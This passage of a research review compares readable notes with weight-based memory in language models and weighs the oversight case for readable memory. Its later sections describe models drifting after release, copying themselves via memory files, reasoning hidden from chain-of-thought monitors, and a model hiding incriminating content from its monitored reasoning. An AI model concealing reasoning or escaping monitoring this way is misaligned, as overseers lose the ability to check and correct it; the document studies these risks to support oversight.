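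Chu also replaced one prescription for each of 13 patients with one of double the strength. Both models reported the new strength for all 13 when they re-read the documents, but for only eight or nine when they used rebuilt or repaired notes. In all 18 failures with notes, the model was given the new strength but left it out. Re-reading caused more omissions of other medicines, so its overall advantage was not statistically significant. The main tests in a follow-up study found no significant difference either.

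In one control, Chu left the old notes in place, which resembles leaving weights without a correction. The models never reported the new strength, and for eight of the 13 patients they gave the old one. The system can fix this in text by deleting or replacing the note, but there is no equally simple way to delete the same fact from weights. After Chu withdrew a document and removed the notes derived from it, no model listed the withdrawn drug in 288 attempts.

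The samples are small and both models are old, so the exact error rates may not apply to current systems. The experiment still gives a good reason to keep the original documents as well as the notes, so that the model can return to them when a decision matters.

### Recording where a note came from

A note is useful for auditing only if the system records its source when writing it. A summary that merges three documents does not show which document supplied each claim, and a reader who tries to work this out later may choose the wrong one. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines provenance as the source, time and transformation behind a stored item. It also warns that a summary can score well on recall tests but drop the exact name or date that a later action needs.

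Few systems seem to prioritize this. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers focus more on collecting and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or discarding it. They call rollback (undoing a change and its consequences) the rarest capability. Chu cites a test by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which each of five memory systems failed at least once to enforce the withdrawal of a record.

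In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do. None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from source to action, and few systems report having logs that would reveal tampering. They found the works by following citations from 15 starting works, so they may have missed some.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish evidence that supports a decision from information that influences it. For example, a false note can cause an action without justifying it. The same distinction matters for a system with weight memory, because a model may cite an accurate note while the decision comes from something in its weights. Changing the note and checking whether the decision changes would help show whether the note influenced it.

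For weights trained from text, the record also needs to show which training sessions used each version of a note. If someone corrects the date of the Tuesday meeting, the overseer can find every session that trained on the old date. Without this information, the overseer would know the note was wrong but not whether the weights had learned the old date.

### Tokens, storage and agreement

Maintaining notes can take more tokens than it saves. In Chu's final test on short records, local repair used 3.5 to 4.3 times as many tokens as re-reading, counting the initial extraction, the update and every use.

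Longer records changed this result. When Chu added documents that the task didn't need, bringing each record to about 10,000 tokens, notes became cheaper than re-reading everything after 2 to 14 uses. Part of the saving came about because some extractions hit a length limit and left material out. Re-reading only the permitted documents was cheapest at every length because it skipped the added material. Notes may have a clearer advantage when a task depends on a large amount of relevant text, but Chu did not test that.

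Training weights from text takes additional compute. The sleep framework generated five dreams for each of 200 passages, or 1,000 in all. While learning to write useful dreams, it also finetuned a separate copy of the model for each dream it selected.

Keeping the source text alongside the weights trained on it takes little extra storage. In a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 numbers, one expert of rank 64 has 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 numbers, or about a megabyte at two bytes each. The identifiers of 5,000 tokens of source text take only 20 kilobytes. Saving a complete copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes far more, 16 gigabytes, though a system could save only the blocks that change.

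Keeping the text and weights consistent is likely to take the most work. Suppose a system trains every night, and someone finds an error in a note 30 nights after the model first learned it. Fully removing the error means restoring the weights from before the model learned it and repeating all 30 sessions with the corrected note. Training the current weights on the correction takes much less computing, but the error may remain in them and reappear when a question is worded differently.

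An overseer can look for disagreements between the weights and the notes by removing the notes from the model's context, asking the model about their contents and comparing its answers with the current text. Facts that have changed deserve the most attention, because an old answer shows that the weights are out of date. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the weights are current, since the model may still act on the old fact in situations the questions did not cover.

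## What readable memory costs in ability, and whether to pay for it

Most of the designs described so far don't affect the model's ability. A write log, an analysis of a copied state, and a trained reader that runs on a copy all leave the model's computation unchanged. These designs need extra storage and computation, and the model runs more slowly if replay has to be exact.

Restricting the memory can make a model perform worse, although most of the measured losses are small and some restrictions help. Slots, for example, improved recall over dense memory, though by less when they started empty. Reducing LaCT to plain linear attention made its predictions only slightly worse. Nobody seems to have measured how much ability a model loses when its developer trains the memory to be decodable. Most of the dispute is about the strictest restriction, which is to give up weight memory and keep only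 text.

### How much a summary must leave out

At 16 bits per number, one head's 128 by 128 state takes 262,144 bits. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a 200-token summary can carry at most 200 × log₂(150,000), or about 3,440 bits. That is about 1/76 of the size of one head's state, so a summary of even one head must be selective. Qwen3.5-27B has 2,304 of these heads.

This bound compares storage sizes, so it is a poor guide to how much the model can retrieve. Lindqvist and Orvieto measured retrieval directly in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*. They trained small models on lists of random key-value pairs and counted how many values each model returned correctly when the keys reappeared. The count grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one for every 36 with a vocabulary of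 32,768. Changing the number of parameters or heads without changing the size of the state made much less difference.

By this ratio, a 128 by 128 state holds about 512 pairs. Specifying one of the 4,096 possible value tokens takes 12 bits, so the retrievable values amount to about 6,100 bits, or 2.3% of the state's nominal size. Written as text, 512 pairs take 1,024 tokens, so a 200-token summary could list about a fifth of them. The shortfall for one full head is therefore roughly fivefold instead of 76-fold.

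Together, however, the heads of Qwen3.5-27B could hold about a million pairs, at one pair per 36 numbers, if each head stored something different. This estimate extrapolates from tests on at most a single layer, which retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs. The heads of a real model also probably store much of the same material. Still, the estimate suggests that a complete readout of a fully used memory could be longer than the text the model had read.

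### Capacity that ordinary training leaves unused

Ordinary language models don't seem to use their memory this fully. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a model with about 340 million parameters and plain delta-rule memory the same passage twice in a row, and measured how often it correctly predicted the next token of the second copy. With a passage of 4,096 tokens, it was right about half the time, hardly better than when it had never seen the passage. After finetuning on copying, it was right 99.8% of the time with a state of the same size.

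The state had enough room, but ordinary training rarely rewarded the model for using it. This kind of recall helps most when a token completes a rare word pair that has already appeared in the same context, and only 1.7% of tokens in a sample of web text did so.

An ordinary model's state may therefore hold far fewer exact items than its capacity suggests, so a short summary could cover a larger share of them. The rest of the state may still hold information about topic or style that improves predictions but can't be retrieved as an item, and a list of facts would miss it.

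These experiments also give a rough idea of how much ability a model loses when training pushes its memory towards holding exact contents. Finetuning on copying cut the model's accuracy on text it had not already seen from 49.4% to 22.4%. A gentler method repeated some sentences within the training texts and gave more weight to predictions that depended on distant text. Using it for the last fifth of training raised accuracy at extracting facts from documents by an average of 18.5 percentage points across four kinds of memory, but also raised perplexity on ordinary text by 2.0. When a model with Kimi Delta Attention was trained this way from the start, it reached 48.9% on document extraction, close to the 52.1% of a model with ordinary attention, and its perplexity rose by 1.8.

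A model can retrieve items perfectly from a code that people can't read, so better recall doesn't make a memory readable. But a readable memory would also have to keep items distinct, as good recall requires, so training for readability could carry a similar penalty.

### Replacing weight memory with the text itself

If a developer used only text as memory, the simplest replacement for fast weights would be full attention over everything the model has read. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* compares the two. In its fast-weight design, attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, the model trains on what it has just read. This changes feed-forward weights in the last quarter of its blocks.

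A version with 3 billion parameters predicted text slightly better than a full-attention model at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and it processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast. But training it was 3.4 times slower at 8,000 tokens, the length used for most training.

Its exact recall was much worse. The table shows how often each model found an item hidden in 128,000 tokens.

| Hidden item | Full attention | 8,000-token window alone | Window plus weight memory |
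|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-key | 99% | 7% | 6% |
| Number | 86% | 5% | 5% |
| Long random identifier | 64% | 5% | 3% |

The window covers about 6% of the text, so we would expect these scores from a model that finds an item only when it lies inside the window. The same pattern holds at shorter lengths. At 32,000 tokens, the window covers 25% of the text, and the model with weight memory found the pass-key 24% of the time. The weight memory seems not to have improved exact recall.

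It is less clear how much the stored content helped with prediction. Most of the method's advantage over full attention came from early tokens, and the advantage was already present in the first 1,000, before the memory had stored anything. Part of the gain therefore comes from the slow weights. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, who designed the method, suggest that the starting weights only need to suit the next stretch of text, because later updates will adapt them to whatever follows. In a 760-million-parameter model, adding the method to full attention lowered the prediction loss by 0.018, but the same effect could explain some of that reduction.

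Within a single conversation, a developer who replaced this memory with full attention would lose speed but very little measured ability, and would gain exact recall. This comparison only covers models of up to 3 billion parameters and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. A model that works for weeks can't keep everything it reads in its context, so the choice is between notes and lasting changes to the weights.

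### Notes and weights tested side by side

Two studies from November 2026 compare notes with weights directly. Both store memory in LoRA adapters that the system trains between tasks or sessions, so their results apply to fast weights only by analogy.

The first concerns skills. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave models a series of 200 grid puzzles built from 25 hidden rules. Each rule appeared eight times, each time with a new grid, so a model could reuse the rule but not an old answer. Every wrong attempt or request for an example used up part of a budget, and failing a puzzle used all of it. Lenton and colleagues then froze each system and tested it on new grids for the same 25 rules and on 100 new rules. The table shows the share of the budget that Qwen3.5-9B saved compared with a version that kept nothing between puzzles.

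| What the system kept | Familiar rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own notes | −1% | −1% |
| A stronger model's notes, with expert instructions | 34% | No measurable saving |
| The examples it had requested | 37% | −1% |
| One program per rule | 65% | 3% |
| An adapter trained on a stronger model's replies | 57% | 29% |

Readable programs did at least as well as weights on familiar rules, but only weights helped with new ones. The untrained model solved 31 of the 100 new puzzles without the agent software and 18 with it, so part of the gain from training came from learning to operate the software. After training it solved 47 to 52, which means it had also become better at the puzzles themselves.

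Some of the failures of notes had nothing to do with their being text. The stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every puzzle when it worked for itself. But its software showed it only six notes at a time and selected them before the next puzzle was known, so the model saw the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. With expert instructions to store and reuse programs, the same model saved 74% on familiar rules.

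The second study, *Route to Remember* (Fang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), concerns facts about people. It used long conversations with eight users, each spread over more than 100 sessions. After every session, the researchers trained an adapter for that user. Training moved the adapter's answers to questions without notes towards the answers the same model gave with notes.

On 1,438 questions about recent sessions, the adapter answered 59.9% correctly. The model scored 51.9% with notes in its context and 47.8% when it searched for relevant notes. But it scored 64.0% with the benchmark's own error-free notes, so mistakes in the notes seem to account for much of the gap. The gap was also smaller in larger models. The adapter led the best text system by 9.4 points at 4 billion parameters, 8.0 at 9 billion and 1.2 at 27 billion. If that trend continues, larger models would lose little factual recall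 by relying on text.

Weight memory also faded faster. When Fang and colleagues repeated the questions 80 sessions later, the adapter's accuracy had fallen to 32.4%, while that of note search had fallen only to 40.1%. The adapter also invented answers, such as salaries and body weights that users had never mentioned. A model that searches notes can detect when nothing relevant came up, but a model relying on weights has no comparable check. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that it is also possible to measure how full a text store is, but not how full weights are.

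The best system used both an adapter and readable notes. The adapter answered first, and a checker compared its answer with the stored notes. If the notes didn't support the answer, the model without the adapter wrote a new one from the notes. Adding the readable notes raised accuracy to 66.1%, although the system did worse on questions that contradicted what the user had said earlier. Only 38% of the adapter's answers passed the check, so most of the final answers came from the notes.

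Neither study tested fast weights. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) compares fast weights with summaries and note search in models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. On one of its four groups of tasks, models of this size scored so close to zero that the researchers had to remove questions before they could tell the methods apart. Tests on small models may therefore be unable to measure how much either kind of memory helps with difficult tasks.

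### The safety case for readable memory

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* belongs to a 2026 series on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. It argues that a model that keeps learning after release is much more dangerous if its updates are unreadable and unbounded. With unbounded updates, a model can drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested.

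The argument starts from the fact that developers filter the training data, train the model and test it before they release it, so no later learning can undo their safety measures. That protection is lost if the model keeps learning after release. It can then pick up information that the developer had filtered out, revise its goals while reflecting on a conflict between them, or pass a harmful goal to other copies through a shared memory. If the memory is text, overseers can look for such changes and delete them. They can also filter what the model retained, whereas with unreadable memory they can filter only what it was shown.

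The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) makes a similar argument about testing. It describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons. The assistant learns that complying usually satisfies people, so it refuses less and less over thousands of conversations. The safety report is now out of date, even though nobody has attacked the model. It is also harder for the developer to delete a harmful pattern from weights than to delete a harmful document.

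Both arguments apply most strongly to memory that persists. In a gated-delta model such as Qwen3.5, the slow weights stay fixed, including those that make the model refuse harmful requests. The memory state normally starts empty in each conversation, so habits can't build up in it over months unless the operator carries the state over between conversations. Within a conversation, the state can still change the model's behaviour, but so can the text in its context, and an overseer can recompute the state from a token log. The case for giving up ability for readability is therefore much stronger for something like Google's sleep framework than for the fast weights in today's hybrids.

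Readable memory would not make old test results valid again, because months of readable notes also change how a model behaves. The LessWrong post acknowledges that testers would struggle to invent realistic notes before release. Text also carries its own risk, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in ordinary files can reproduce itself by copying them, without having to steal any weights. The post still treats unreadable shared memory as the greater danger.

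Some of the proposed safeguards would reduce the model's ability only slightly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what a model learned, testing it again when it drifts past a set limit, and keeping safety behaviour in stable parts separate from the parts that learn. The LessWrong post suggests withholding each update until a monitor has approved the output that led to it, with little expected loss of ability. A system with fast weights could do this by restoring a snapshot whenever the monitor rejects the output.

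Separating the parts may be hardest. End-to-End Test-Time Training already adds a fixed feed-forward layer to each block that learns at test time, to protect knowledge from pretraining. But the changing layer in the same block also affects the output, and nobody has shown that refusals would survive in such a block.

### The case for learning in weights

The LessWrong post quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that some learning can't take place in text. His example is how humans since 30,000 BC have invented new fields and built further fields on top of them. He doubts that language models can do this at all. If they can, he argues, their weights will have to change, because a model relying on its context would have to hold centuries of unfamiliar ideas there, with nothing in its training to help it understand them.

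Only training the weights helped on new puzzle rules, which lends this some support, though on a much smaller scale. Lenton and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Luna in three agent programs. With expert instructions, its stored notes and programs saved 62 to 72% on familiar rules but again had no measurable benefit on new ones. A skill may consist of many small adjustments to how a model searches for an answer, which are hard to write down.

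However, Byrnes's argument supports training slow weights. It gives no reason to prefer fast weights to notes, because a fixed-size state that fades within thousands of tokens could not hold centuries of new ideas either. The argument also allows a compromise. According to the LessWrong post, companies will plausibly keep freely learning models mostly in-house and periodically release tested, fixed snapshots. Customers would get the new skills without using a model that changes after testing, but the company's staff would still work with the untested version, and developers of open models might not follow the same practice.

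### The case that notes will be enough

In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay argues that long contexts, short notes and detailed documentation can do nearly everything people want from learning on the job. After each task, the model writes a few notes that stay permanently in its context, and longer documents it can look up.

HunterJay gives the example of a model with a context of one million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model completes ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes for each, the other half fills up in 50 days. By then, a new model may be available that can compress the old notes and use them better. At 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last more than a year. The developer could train a model to write useful notes by rewarding it for how well a fresh copy performs with them.

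The numbers are invented, as HunterJay says, and the training method is an untested sketch. Under the proposal, real gains in intelligence would still come only with each new model, so it doesn't answer Byrnes. Its strongest support is the small gap between notes and weights that Fang and colleagues found at 27 billion parameters. The puzzle results count against it, at least for skills that have to carry over to new problems.

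HunterJay proposes penalising long notes so that they fit in the context, but warns that this could push models towards dense language that is hard to read. A developer might then give up weight memory and still end up with notes that overseers can't follow. To prevent this, the reward would also have to depend on whether a person, or a separate model standing in for one, can understand the notes.

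### A precedent in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI has faced a similar choice about reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning as text before they answer, and companies monitor this chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) and other outlets reported that GPT-6 Astra uses a looped architecture, in which the model runs some of its layers several times before producing each token. With more loops, the model can do more reasoning that never appears as text.

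OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the use of this technique. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", according to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* Depth here means the number of steps that must run one after another. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure how many such steps a model can take without passing through something readable, so outsiders could compare companies' designs.

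The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model whose number of loops was adjustable but set low. OpenAI could then raise the number whenever competition made that attractive. A limit on memory would have the same weakness if the developer could lift it by changing a setting.

The precedent concerns hidden computation, not lasting memory. Astra's loops pass nothing between tokens beyond what an ordinary transformer passes, whereas fast weights are meant to carry information forward. The LessWrong post on continual learning warns that a model able to read and write an opaque memory without producing text could extend its hidden reasoning without limit. A comparable commitment for memory would therefore have to cover the state's size, how long it lasts, and how much the model can do with it between readable outputs.

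Astra's reasoning is less readable than its predecessor's, despite the limit on its loops. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, controls its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack, OpenAI was confident that changes to the architecture had not caused the decline. The decline coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without first writing out the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI's ability to rely on such monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

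Even if a developer limits what a model can store in its weights and requires it to keep written notes, the model might rely on the notes less as it becomes more capable. An overseer would therefore have to keep testing whether the notes still influence what the model does.
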